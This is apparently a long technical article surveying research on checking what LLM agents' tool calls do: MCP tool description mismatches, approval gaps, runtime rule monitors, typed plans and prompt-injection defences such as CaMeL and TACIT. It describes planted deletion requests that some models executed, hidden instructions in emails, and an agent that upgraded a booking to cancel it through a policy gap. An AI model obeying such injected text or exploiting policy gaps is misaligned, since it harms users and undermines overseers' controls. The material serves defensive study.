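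Some server developers and some application developers rely on the other side to confirm destructive calls. One mapping server skips its own confirmation by default, according to its instructions, "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications and found that 60.7 percent of the pairs would run a call with no enforced human approval. The figure depends heavily on the choice of applications, and falls to 47.5 percent with seven closed-source products, whose behaviour the researchers took from documentation. It also counts every pair equally, however many people use it. In live tests with several software kits, the researchers planted a deletion request in a tool's output. Four of five inexpensive models carried it out, in about half of those four models' runs.

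If every application followed the cautious defaults and prompted for each tool that lacks a read-only or non-destructive label, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. Users would also get a large number of prompts. Among tools that the extraction program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve a call would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. If every destructive tool instead refused to run when it couldn't reach a person, there would be no unapproved calls, but 71.0 percent of the pairs would end in refusal, because most applications don't pass on the server's request for approval.

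The remaining 5.4 percent are tools that the researchers judged destructive but whose owners label read-only or non-destructive. Once the researchers added the destructive tools that their extraction program had missed, the figure for all 41 programs was at least 10.6 percent. Some of these cases are disagreements over what "destructive" means, since the human reviewers found that the language models had applied the word to a few reversible actions, such as renaming a project. But a client that skips its prompt because of a label has no protection when the label is wrong.

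### Comparing descriptions with code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tool descriptions with the programs behind them. They write Φ for what a tool is for and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, and distinguish what the description claims from what the code does. A tool is inconsistent when

(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

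A tool is inconsistent with its description if its function differs from the one described, or if it has an effect that the description omits. The description may list effects that the tool doesn't have, just as the requirement R ⊆ M allows for a safe effect model. The condition on function is stricter, so a tool that does less than its description claims is also inconsistent.

One tool in the study is described as converting a PDF "locally" but uploads the file to an outside service. Another is described as saving code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions so that anyone on the machine can run it. A third, which places orders on an exchange, is described as requiring the user's approval for each order, but its code submits the order directly. The study doesn't assume that such mismatches are meant to deceive. Some developers change the code without updating the description,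 and some describe features they haven't built yet.

To find such cases in large numbers, the researchers wrote a program called DCIChecker. It locates each tool in a server's Python code and collects the tool's description, its main function and any project functions that the main function calls, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of secret settings, with their arguments where it can work them out. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the collected code.

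The wording of the question strongly affected the model's answers. On 400 real, hand-labelled tools, a prompt asking whether the description and the code were consistent found only 47.2 percent of the inconsistencies. A prompt asking whether they were *in*consistent found all of them, but 21 percent of its alarms were false. DCIChecker uses both prompts, and when the answers differ, it asks the model a third time to weigh the two explanations. It needed this third step for 38 percent of the tools.

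The researchers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93 percent, as inconsistent. Another 2,170 tools had no description to compare, so the rate among described tools was 11.2 percent. The flagged tools were on 775 servers, or 35 percent, and 183 of those servers had 60 percent of the flagged tools. A buyer who finds one bad description on a server therefore has good reason to inspect the server's other tools.

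The most common problem, accounting for 35.4 percent of the flagged tools, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. Many of these tools would disappoint a user without endangering anything. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 percent, or about 473 tools. More tools probably have them, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main problem. Their table of examples lists the order tool first as an overclaim and second as a hidden change of state. A checker that relied on the promised approval would let through the action that the approval was supposed to control.

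### How many mismatches the study missed

DCIChecker has a reported *recall* of 97.5 percent, meaning that it found 97.5 percent of the inconsistent tools in the study's labelled sample. The sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had not, but in the whole collection unflagged tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. The sample therefore underrepresents unflagged tools, the group that contains all the misses. The correction below is a separate calculation based on the study's counts.

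| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Described tools in the collection | 1,907 | 15,123 |
| Tools in the labelled sample | 200 | 200 |
| Inconsistent tools in the sample | 192 | 5 |
| Estimated inconsistent tools in the collection | 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831 | 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378 |

Within the sample, recall is 192 / (192 + 5) = 97.5 percent. For the whole collection, it is about 1,831 / (1,831 + 378) = 83 percent. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five misses. A 95 percent confidence interval for a rate of 5 in 200 runs from about 0.8 to 5.7 percent, which would put recall between roughly 68 and 94 percent. The correction also raises the estimated share of described tools that are inconsistent from 11.2 to about 13 percent.

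The same sample favors DCIChecker over its competitors. Of the 197 inconsistent tools, 192 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, so inconsistencies that only another program would detect had little chance of being included. DCIChecker found those 192, while MCPDiff, an earlier program that the researchers rebuilt from its published description, found 90. A set of 280 artificial inconsistencies avoids this problem, and DCIChecker found 263 of them and MCPDiff 112. DCIChecker did worst on vague descriptions, finding 26 out of 40.

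An auditor who wants fewer misses could use only the suspicious prompt, which caught all five of the missed tools. The study's figures imply that this prompt also raised at least 45 false alarms among the 200 unflagged tools. At that rate, an auditor would have to read about 3,800 more reports to find the 378 missed tools. A company that connects ten tools to its planner would have only two or three extra reports to read, which may be reasonable, but the workload would hardly be reasonable for a registry.

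### Reading the code

Shi and colleagues recommend that developers of client programs vet tools before use and isolate the risky ones, and that tool authors revise descriptions whenever the code changes. A company that writes its own effect models would naturally begin with the code. The auditor should obtain the exact package that will run, including the libraries it depends on, and follow every call until it reaches an operation on files, the network, other programs or secret settings. The auditor then builds the effect model from these operations and the arguments they can take. The owner's description is useful mainly for checking against the result, because a discrepancy often indicates a mistake in one or the other.

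This reading has to go further than DCIChecker's. An upload hidden in an outside library, or four calls below the main function, may never reach the language model that judges the tool. A model can also miss an effect in code it does receive, or report one that isn't there. Afsar cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of a sample of alerts from MCP security scanners. A person therefore needs to confirm an automated reader's findings before they go into an effect model.

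Some effects aren't visible in the code. The storage address may come from a settings file, or the program may download more code when it starts. For a remote service, the auditor usually has no code to read. Even if the provider publishes some, the company can't easily confirm that the provider's machines run that version. According to Afsar, 49.7 percent of the servers in the MCP registry were available only as remote services on 22 August 2026.

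### Running the tool in isolation

An auditor can also run the tool on a separate machine that holds nothing valuable, record the machine's state before and after each call, and compare the two records. The auditor will detect changes only in the parts of the state they chose to record, as four of Shi and colleagues' examples illustrate.

| Behaviour missing from the description | What would reveal it |
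|---|---|
| Leaves intermediate files on the disk | A list of all files before and after |
| Changes a file's permissions | A record of permissions as well as contents |
| Uploads a PDF to an outside service | A record of network traffic, since the local files stay the same |
| Adds a secret key to its reply | A test machine that has a recognisable secret key to leak |

The starting states matter as much as the records. The auditor should test `upload` with a bucket that already has an object with the same name, a path that is a symbolic link, a missing file and a connection that drops halfway. Comparing the machine's state again after a day can also reveal work that the tool scheduled for later.

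If a test produces a pair of starting and resulting states outside the effect model M, the model needs correction, but it may still be wrong after a hundred tests that produce only pairs inside M. An effect that occurs in a random 1 percent of calls has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent chance of never appearing in a hundred independent tests, and about a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 300.

These figures hold only if the test calls resemble the real ones. They don't apply to a tool that changes its behaviour on a certain date, handles one customer's account differently or detects that it is running on a test machine. Reading the code may reveal such a condition, so neither method replaces the other.

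An isolated test also can't show what happens on machines the auditor doesn't control. If the auditor connects `upload` to an imitation of the storage service, the test shows which bytes the tool sends and where, but not what the real provider does with them. With a test account at the real provider, the auditor can upload a file and then check through the provider's interface whether the object exists, whether any other object has changed and who has permission to read it, though this still depends on the provider's answers.

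The company could also put a unique web address in the test file. If the address is visited, a person or an automatic scanner has read at least part of the file. Even without a visit, the provider may have copied the file to a partner firm that hasn't opened it, so a lack of visits doesn't justify a less cautious effect model.

### Repeating the audit after updates

An audit applies to one version of a tool. If the company runs the tool on its own server, it can turn off automatic updates and store checksums of the package and its libraries. If a checksum changes, the gate should stop accepting calls to the tool until someone has read the changes and run the tests again. This detects ordinary updates, but it doesn't cover instructions or data that the tool fetches from elsewhere while it runs.

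The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server change its list of tools, and servers that support notifications should tell subscribed clients when the list changes. A client can also compare each new description and set of labels with the stored version. Neither precaution detects new code behind an old description. Afsar cites measurements by Bharti, who followed about 19,000 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6 percent rewrote their descriptions. The figure doesn't show how many changed their code in that time, but an unchanged description is weak evidence that the tool is unchanged.

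A remote provider can replace its program at any moment, and the company has no package whose checksum it could compare. If the company repeats its tests every night, it can notice a visible change within about a day, though someone then needs time to react. A contract that requires notice of changes may help, but the company has to trust the provider to comply. Nightly tests can't detect a change that affects only what the provider does internally with uploaded files.

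### Tools without reliable labels

The effect model for an unaudited tool should include every effect that the tool's permissions allow. MCP's defaults for missing labels are close to this, but a checker should also apply the same model to labelled tools unless there is other evidence that the labels are true. Otherwise, the owner of a harmful tool could escape scrutiny by setting `readOnlyHint` to true, while an owner who left a label blank because they were unsure would face more restrictions.

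On its own, this policy makes a checker refuse nearly everything. Sending every doubtful call to a person instead would probably be tiresome, judging by the 82.6 percent figure from Yao and colleagues. The practical remedy is to narrow the permissions. Besides confining the log tool's account to one directory, the company can use a network filter to let the tool connect to only one address. This leaves a short list of possible effects, even if nobody knows what the tool's code does.

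Permissions limit what a tool can do, but they don't show which of the permitted effects will occur. If `delete` may remove any file in the log directory, the company still doesn't know whether it will remove only the file named in the call. The company's permissions also don't apply to a provider's machines, so a planner that must use an unaudited remote service should send it only data that the company would be willing to make public.

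## Stating the rules that effects are checked against

An effect model describes what a call can change. To decide whether that change is acceptable, the checker also needs rules that a program can evaluate. The company in the log example could write three kinds of rule. A *permission* limits individual calls, a *state condition* must hold throughout the job, and an *order rule* constrains the sequence of calls.

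```
permission
  upload(path, bucket)  only if path leads into /srv/app/logs
                        and bucket = archive
  delete(path)          only if path leads into /srv/app/logs

state condition
  for each of the 40 originals f, at every moment:
    f is still on the disk, or
    archive holds an object with the same hash as f's last contents

order rule
  before each delete(path) there is an upload(path, archive),
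  and after that upload a comparison that returned "match"
```

A *hash* is a checksum designed so that nobody can find two different files with the same value. The three rules give different results in cases that could easily come up, although they may look like versions of one requirement.

| What the planner proposes | Permission | State condition | Order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a log that nobody has copied | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
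| Delete a log that last night's backup already put in the archive | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Upload and compare two files named `access.log`, the second copy replacing the first, then delete both | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Copy an order record to the archive, compare it, then delete the original | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

The order rule only approximates the company's goal, which is to avoid losing a log. It forbids a harmless deletion in the second row and allows a harmful one in the third. Its advantage is that the checker needs only a record of earlier calls and their results, whereas to apply the state condition it needs information about what the bucket holds. The state condition can also fail without any call from the planner, for example if the provider deletes stored objects after 90 days. No gate on the planner's calls can prevent this, so the company has to turn off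 the expiry or limit the condition to the duration of the job.

The boundary between the kinds isn't sharp. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a state can include whatever history a rule needs, and "f's last contents" is already history.

### Permissions in practice

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules on an agent's actions. Each rule has a triggering event, a list of conditions and a response. The company's limit on deletions would look like this:

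```
rule @protect_other_files
trigger delete
check !leads_into_log_directory
enforce stop
end
```

If every condition is true when the event occurs, the monitor carries out the response. It can stop the agent, ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or run a predefined action. The conditions are short Python functions, so a developer can test almost anything about the call.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent attempted to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. In two categories the rules flagged none of the 58 programs, but on inspection those programs didn't contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without these two categories the share is 91 percent, in line with the paper's summary figure of over 90 percent. The researchers also judged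 17 percent of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

The rules reduced the share of hazardous tasks that a household robot completed to zero in all ten categories, down from 79 percent in one of them. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results are good evidence that someone who knows about a danger can write a rule against it, but they don't show how many unforeseen dangers a set of rules would cover.

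A later test was less favourable. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) translated their own rules for an airline's customer service into AgentSpec's format. The agent still broke at least one rule in 14 to 38 percent of tasks, depending on the language model. The researchers were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, Soteria, and some of the gap may come from their translation.

### Rules on order and data flow

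Soteria's rules are logical formulas about the *trace*, the list of calls so far with their arguments and results. One airline rule requires the agent to check that nobody has flown any part of a booking before cancelling it:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.booking = c.booking ∧ c′.result = true

For every cancellation c, there must be a check c′ that came earlier (c′ ≺ c), was for the same booking and returned "true". Without the same-booking condition, the agent could check one booking and cancel another.

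Soteria's rules can also restrict where a value comes from. A refund rule requires the amount to depend on the result of an earlier booking lookup, which prevents the agent from making up a figure. The rule's dependence requirement doesn't force the amount to equal the fare, so an agent that doubled the fare it had looked up would still satisfy that part of the rule. For the log job, a similar rule could require every path passed to `delete` to come from the directory listing. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes another runtime monitor, Agent-C, which He and colleagues say supports constraints on both order and data flow.

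### Permissions or state conditions

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that permissions are too hard to prove safe, because the person writing them must foresee every situation in which a permitted call could do harm. For example, it is much harder to list all the situations in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead an autonomous car to crash than to state that the car must not crash. They propose that this person instead state the condition that must hold and supply models of the tools, and that the planner prove that each call preserves the condition.

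The example travel contract caps total spending at €2,000. A permission could cap each payment at €500, but five €500 payments would exceed the budget, and the planner couldn't book a €900 hotel that fits within it. The contract also requires that only the consulate receive the client's passport. A permission on the sending tool would have the same effect until somebody added a second tool that can send files, which would need a rule of its own. The contract already covers the new tool because its condition applies to the state, whichever tool changes it.

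The case for permissions is that people can read them easily and a program can check them immediately without a proof. AgentSpec's checks add only milliseconds. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that no general procedure can decide every condition their contracts can express, and a planner that doesn't find a proof in time can't act.

State conditions also require foresight, because their author has to know which states are bad and whoever models the tools has to know the tools' effects. A permission listing what is allowed sometimes requires less. The robot in Wang and colleagues' tests may pour water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, so it won't pour any onto a laptop even if the rule's author never thought of laptops.

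Some requirements also have no precise bad state. The travel contract is supposed to exclude unsuitable hotels, so the parties agree on a language model and a prompt, and accept only hotels that the model rates at least 7 out of 10. A hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. The proof would then establish only that the rating was high enough, so it would be no more reliable than the rating as evidence that the hotel is suitable.

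For the log job, a permission works better when there are only a few acceptable answers, such as which buckets may receive data. State conditions work better for losses that can happen in many ways and for totals that build up over several calls.

### Why blocking calls can't force a required step

The rules so far are *safety* rules, which forbid something, so a planner that does nothing satisfies all of them. A run that breaks a safety rule does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. A *liveness* rule requires something to happen eventually, for example that the planner delete every original whose copy matches. An unfinished run can't have broken this rule, because the planner may still delete those originals.

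Ciliberto and colleagues cite Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor that watches a program and stops unacceptable behaviour can enforce only safety rules. Such a monitor can refuse the planner's next call, but it can't cause a call that the planner fails to make.

One of Soteria's rules for file tools requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. The monitor checks safety rules before every call, but it can check this rule only when the task ends. It can then report a missing read, but the write has already happened. If the agent submits a complete plan in advance, a checker can at least confirm that every path to completion includes the required read.

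The company can often replace a liveness rule with a safety rule. If the checker refuses each new upload until the planner has compared the previous copy, the planner can still abandon the job but can't continue without the comparison. A deadline such as "by day 30" also helps, because a run that misses it breaks the rule at a definite moment.

Meeting a deadline, however, requires something other than the planner that can act. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the software that checks the proofs also closes the travel contract before its 30-day limit and refunds a €300 deposit if the agency hasn't finished. An AgentSpec rule can run a prepared action when the agent finishes its task. Software that can act this way belongs to the trusted base. If the company prepared an action that deletes the remaining originals, that action would also need to satisfy the state condition.

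### From written policy to formulas

Most organisations already have rules in handbooks and contracts, and language models can help translate them into formulas. He and colleagues had a model draft Soteria's formulas from written policies and tool descriptions, then checked each policy clause by clause. They required at least one formula for every rule about changes to stored data, as long as the record of tool calls contained enough information to enforce it. They wrote any missing formulas themselves.

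This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a shop and 41 for a collection of file, database, email and software tools. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added some that were missing. Their report that Soteria never broke a rule therefore refers to the revised list.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, measured how often a model's draft contract is right. They asked three language models to write contracts for 164 small Python functions, using only each function's name, inputs and description. They call a contract *sound* if it never raises a false alarm, meaning that it admits only valid inputs and accepts the correct program's output for each of them. A contract is *complete* if every faulty program violates it for some input. A contract can be sound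 but useless, for example if it admits only valid inputs but accepts every output.

The researchers asked a model to write only a postcondition for a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number. The model wrote that the result must divide the number and have no smaller divisor other than 1. This doesn't require the result to be the largest prime factor, and a program that always returned 1 would pass.

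When they asked for full contracts, the results were as follows.

| Model | Sound at the first attempt | Complete, among the sound contracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Chat) | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 25.2% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 66.7% | 12.9% |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate that 9 to 24 percent of first attempts were both sound and complete. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers counted a contract as sound if an automatic search found no counterexample within 60 seconds, and as complete if the same tool could use it to catch every faulty program in a prepared set, typically 55 per function.

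When GPT-5 wrote only postconditions, 86.6 percent of its drafts passed all the ordinary tests, but only 13.0 percent survived the search over all inputs, mostly because the drafts didn't exclude invalid inputs.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The tasks were also easier than most policies in one respect, since each function had an exact correct answer. The survey by Dantas and colleagues, which reported low rates of correct translation into a planning language, describes a similar pattern, in which translations usually have valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. The survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very low in certainty, so the exact rates matter less than the kind of error. The most common fault in Richter and Wehrheim's results is a formula that is true of correct behaviour but too weak, and a reviewer who only checks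 whether each formula is true will miss it.

### Finding rules that say the wrong thing

Reviewers can find such faults by working out what a formula does in particular cases, as several of Soteria's published formulas illustrate. The published versions are abbreviated, so the running code may be stricter.

| Rule in words | Formula as printed | Case with the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight, $50 for a delayed one | The amount matches either rate | Accepts $100 per passenger for a delay |
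| List a directory before deleting a file | Some directory listing came earlier | Accepts deletion of a log after a listing of `/tmp` |
| Don't delete important files from the command line | The command doesn't contain both `rm` and an extension such as `.csv` | Refuses `python format.py sales.csv`, because "format" contains "rm" |
| Database deletions must include a WHERE clause, which selects the rows | The query contains the word WHERE | Accepts `DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1 = 1`, which empties the table |

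The third formula also accepts `find . -name "*.csv" -delete`, which removes the files without using `rm`. Both errors occur because the formula checks the text of the command instead of its effect. With an effect model, the rule could refer to the files a command removes.

For each rule, the company should therefore write down cases that the checker must accept and cases it must refuse, preferably close to the boundary between them. It can easily produce the second group by taking an acceptable plan and breaking it in one place at a time, much as Richter and Wehrheim used faulty versions of a correct program. For the log job, the company could remove a comparison, move a deletion before its upload, change the bucket, add a 41st file or give two copies the same name. If the checker accepts any of these plans, a rule is too weak or missing. Replaying ordinary jobs from the past month would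 reveal rules that are too strict.

### Finding rules that nobody wrote

Missing rules are harder to find, because there is no formula to examine. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so the planner can satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. They suggest having a language model search for results that satisfy all the rules but may be unwanted, and show them to the parties before they sign. They haven't tested how well this works.

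One of the airline tasks shows how an agent can find such a gap by itself. The policy allows customers to cancel business-class bookings, among others. An agent without a monitor upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, but the benchmark gave the agent full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome. As printed, Soteria's formulas would require the agent to check for flown flights and look up the booking again after the upgrade. They would then allow the cancellation, since none forbids upgrading a booking in order to cancel it.

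Comparing the formulas with the policy clause by clause reveals a missing formula only if the policy contains the requirement. It may therefore miss that the log job has no rule on how long to keep files for the auditor. A search for unwanted results could reveal this gap by showing the manager an empty log directory to accept or reject.

The search can vary only what the effect model records. If the model has no entry for who can read the bucket, no result will show the logs open to the public, and the manager won't see the case that most needs a rule. The company should therefore also ask other people what could go wrong with these files. They should be people who know the data but did not help write the model, such as the auditor and whoever handles customers' complaints.

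## Having the planner write a typed plan

A checker that examines one call at a time must approve or reject the first upload before it knows whether the planner will compare the copy. If the planner first writes the whole job as a program, the checker can examine all the steps together before any of them runs. Programming-language researcher Erik Meijer argues for this approach in a talk described in AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026).

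Meijer starts from the type of a function, which states what goes in and what comes out. A language model that only answers questions has the type `Question → Answer`. Once other software runs the tools the model requests, the type becomes `Question → IO Answer`, where `IO` means the computation may act on the world before it returns. Checking the answer is then not enough, because an agent can empty a bank account and still return an acceptable answer.

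Meijer's remedy is for the model to return a plan that a separate component carries out. The plan must be data, a tree of operations that another program can read, because a checker can't analyse a computation that it can only run. AI Engineer gives an example in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs. A plan can finish with an answer, read a file and continue, or remove a file and continue. The rule `NoDeletion` has clauses for only the first two cases, so no plan that contains a removal can satisfy it. A plan that counts a file's characters satisfies the rule whatever the file contains. A proof that the plan satisfies `NoDeletion` doesn't show that the plan is allowed to read that file, and it would be worthless if the program that carries out the plan secretly deleted files while reading them.

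### Types that list effects

A type checker works out what kind of value each expression in a program produces, without running the program. A *type-and-effect system* also works out each expression's effects, which are the operations it may request. In the notation below, effects follow an exclamation mark.

```
closed_logs : Directory → List of Log        ! {list}
upload      : Log, Bucket → Copy             ! {read, send}
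compare     : Log, Copy → Match or Nothing   ! {read}
delete      : Match → Done                   ! {delete}
```

According to the first line, `closed_logs` takes a directory, returns a list of logs the web service has closed, and may request a listing but no other operation. The list of effects therefore includes a kind of frame clause.

The checker combines effects by three simple rules. Two steps in a row have the effects of both. A branch has the effects of both alternatives, because the checker doesn't know which one will run. A loop has the effects of its body, however many times it repeats. With these rules, the checker can type the log job:

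```
1  for log in closed_logs(log_directory):
2      copy = upload(log, archive)
3      m = compare(log, copy)
4      if m is a Match:
5          delete(m)
```

| Line | What the checker works out | Effects so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `closed_logs` receives a directory and returns a list, so `log` is a Log | list |
| 2 | `upload` receives a Log and a Bucket, so `copy` is a Copy | list, read, send |
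| 3 | `m` is either a Match or Nothing | list, read, send |
| 4 | On the next line, `m` must be a Match | list, read, send |
| 5 | `delete` receives the Match it requires | list, read, send, delete |

If the company allows these four effects, the checker accepts the plan. The plan runs on the company's server, so the file names and comparison results no longer have to reach the remote planner.

Suppose the planner changes line 5 to `delete(log)`. The checker rejects the plan, because `log` is a Log and `delete` requires a Match. The planner can't make up a Match, since only `compare` can create one. Each Match also contains the log it refers to, so a plan can't compare one file and delete another. The types thus enforce the rule that a comparison must come before each deletion, so the checker doesn't need a record of earlier calls.

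The effects can cause a rejection too. If the planner added a line that posts each log to a website, every argument might have the right type, but the plan would have a fifth effect that the company hasn't allowed.

### Why a dry run shouldn't erase effects

*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for agent systems that keeps two records of a program's effects. The second record is needed because of *handlers*, pieces of code that intercept a requested operation and supply a result without performing it. Developers use handlers for tests and previews. Most effect systems remove a handled operation from the program's type because it never reaches the outside world.

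In one example, an agent proposes a change to a code repository. A function called `apply` asks a person to approve the change and, if they agree, requests the write. To preview the change, a handler named `DryRun` intercepts the write and lets the program continue without changing any files.

Suppose a developer moves the write ahead of the request for approval. The preview still changes no files, and the write doesn't appear among the effects that escape to the caller, so a rule that covers only escaping effects can't catch the mistake. When somebody runs the code without the handler, it writes to the repository before anyone has approved the change.

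ETAS records the escaping effects in one list and keeps every request, handled or not, in an ordered summary. With g for a request for approval and w for a write, the summary of the correct function and the rule it must satisfy are:

```
summary  A = g ; (1 ⊔ w)
rule     P = 1 ⊔ g ; (g ⊔ w)*
```

The semicolon means "then", ⊔ means "or", 1 means no request, and the star means any number of repetitions. The summary allows an approval request followed by either nothing or one write. The rule permits either making no requests or making an approval request followed by any mixture of approval requests and writes. The compiler checks that the rule permits every sequence in the summary, including unfinished ones. These sequences are the empty sequence, g and gw, and all three pass. The faulty version fails because it begins with w, and the handler doesn't change this because it leaves w in the summary.

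If some sequences in a summary obey the rule and others break it, the compiler accepts the program but adds a runtime monitor, which stops the first forbidden request. If every complete sequence breaks the rule, the compiler rejects the program.

The rule in this example requires only that the program request approval before it writes. The person doesn't have to say yes, and a single request permits any number of later writes, including writes of other changes. An ordinary `if` in the program tests the person's answer. The host, the software that performs the real operations, must separately check that the person consented to the specific change being written.

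Tan and colleagues prove that a program's requests stay within its summary and that the operations it performs stay within its escaping effects. The proof assumes that every operation goes through the host and that no operation has unreported effects.

Their safety evaluation is small. They ran part of a coding agent through ten scripted scenarios. Four finished normally and six stopped where they should. The compiler also accepted two valid test programs and rejected four faulty ones. The researchers wrote all the scenarios and test programs themselves, so the results show that the implementation behaves as designed in cases they thought of, but not how often a planner's programs would contain such faults.

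### Permissions that types can follow

The effect `send` in the log plan doesn't show where the data goes. One way to add this information is to represent permission as a value in the program, called a *capability*. Only code that holds a capability can perform the actions it permits, such as opening files in one directory. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an experimental feature of the programming language Scala that records in each type which capabilities a value may hold. For example, a function that writes text to a file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, while `String -> Unit` is the type of a function that holds no capabilities.

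Their system, TACIT, uses this distinction to protect secrets. A file from a protected directory reaches the program in a wrapper called `Classified`. The program can apply a function to the wrapped text only if the function holds no capabilities, and the result stays in the wrapper. The program can count the words in a contract, for example, but code that also tries to send the contract to a website doesn't compile. If the program prints the wrapped text, the user sees the real content and the planner receives asterisks. A second model that the company trusts can summarise the contract, and its summary stays wrapped too. In the log job, an `upload` tool that accepted wrapped logs would let a remote planner archive the files without reading them.

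The types also limit how long a permission lasts. A program receives access to a directory for one block of code, and the compiler rejects code that keeps that access after the block ends. But TACIT checks at run time whether a path is inside the directory, because the path may be unknown until then.

Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a directory of secrets. Each model faced 120 combinations of an ordinary task and a planted instruction, and 11 requests that asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither model's output contained a secret in any trial. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 revealed them in 11. The wrapper didn't reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent with it and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and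 88.3 percent without it. The researchers suspect that Sonnet's 83.3 percent is partly an artefact, because the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user.

Models also seem able to write in this unfamiliar style. In simulated customer service, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better writing Scala programs than making ordinary tool calls, and no more than 8 percent of any model's programs needed a retry. On a set of software repairs, the one model tested did slightly worse with Scala, at 41.7 percent compared with 43.3.

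TACIT doesn't cover *side channels*, which are ways of passing information through behaviour that the types don't describe. For example, a function with no capabilities could take longer to run if a secret begins with a certain letter, and an observer could learn the letter by timing the function.

### Type-checking every program the agent writes

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) write the whole application in Haskell, including the software around the model. The application asks the model for a program of a certain type. If the program fails the type check, the model receives the error message and tries again. No program from the model runs until it passes the check.

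The paper's main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies, which may contain only records from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The function that adds a record to a file accepts only a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and only the function that fetches records from DBLP can create one. Similarly, `delete` in the log plan requires a `Match`, which only `compare` can create. The program must also have the effect type `BibIO`, which allows searching, fetching and adding records but not calling Haskell's general file-writing function.

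In 100 tasks, the agent produced 925 citations, none of which had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. The types guarantee a record's source, but not its relevance to the user's topic.

A program in this system can read some data and then call the model again for a new program, which must have a type that the surrounding program allows. This lets an agent change its plan partway through a job without gaining permissions. But some checks happen only at run time, including those on file paths and on labels that record who may read data and which sources have influenced it. A program that passes the type check can still fail one of these and stop halfway.

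### CaMeL's labels on data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents Google DeepMind's CaMeL, a defence against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent will read. CaMeL also has the planner write a program, but it checks the data as the program runs.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one model receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, without reading any untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. An instruction hidden in an email can reach only the second model, so it can't add a step to the plan.

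An attacker can still change a value in the plan. If the plan sends a document to an address that the second model found in an email, the attacker may be able to substitute another address. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and the labels on a computed value reflect those of the values it was computed from. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call after checking it and its labels. For instance, a policy could require that the recipient of a private document be one of its permitted readers.

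CaMeL runs these checks at each call, so it may block the ninth step after the first eight have run. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any step runs.

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office and personal tasks, with hostile instructions planted in the data that agents read. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on it and quote CaMeL's results with the same two models. The first four numeric columns give the percentage of tasks completed.

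| System and model | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 of 963 |
| TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 of 963 |
| CaMeL, o4-mini-high | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 of 963 |
| TACIT, o4-mini-high | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 of 963 |

CaMeL and TACIT both stopped nearly every attack. In the one attack that succeeded against TACIT, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another. Odersky and colleagues call the completion rates comparable, but each system did much worse than the other in some tests. CaMeL completed almost no travel tasks with Gemini, while TACIT was 28.5 points behind CaMeL on workspace tasks with o4-mini-high.

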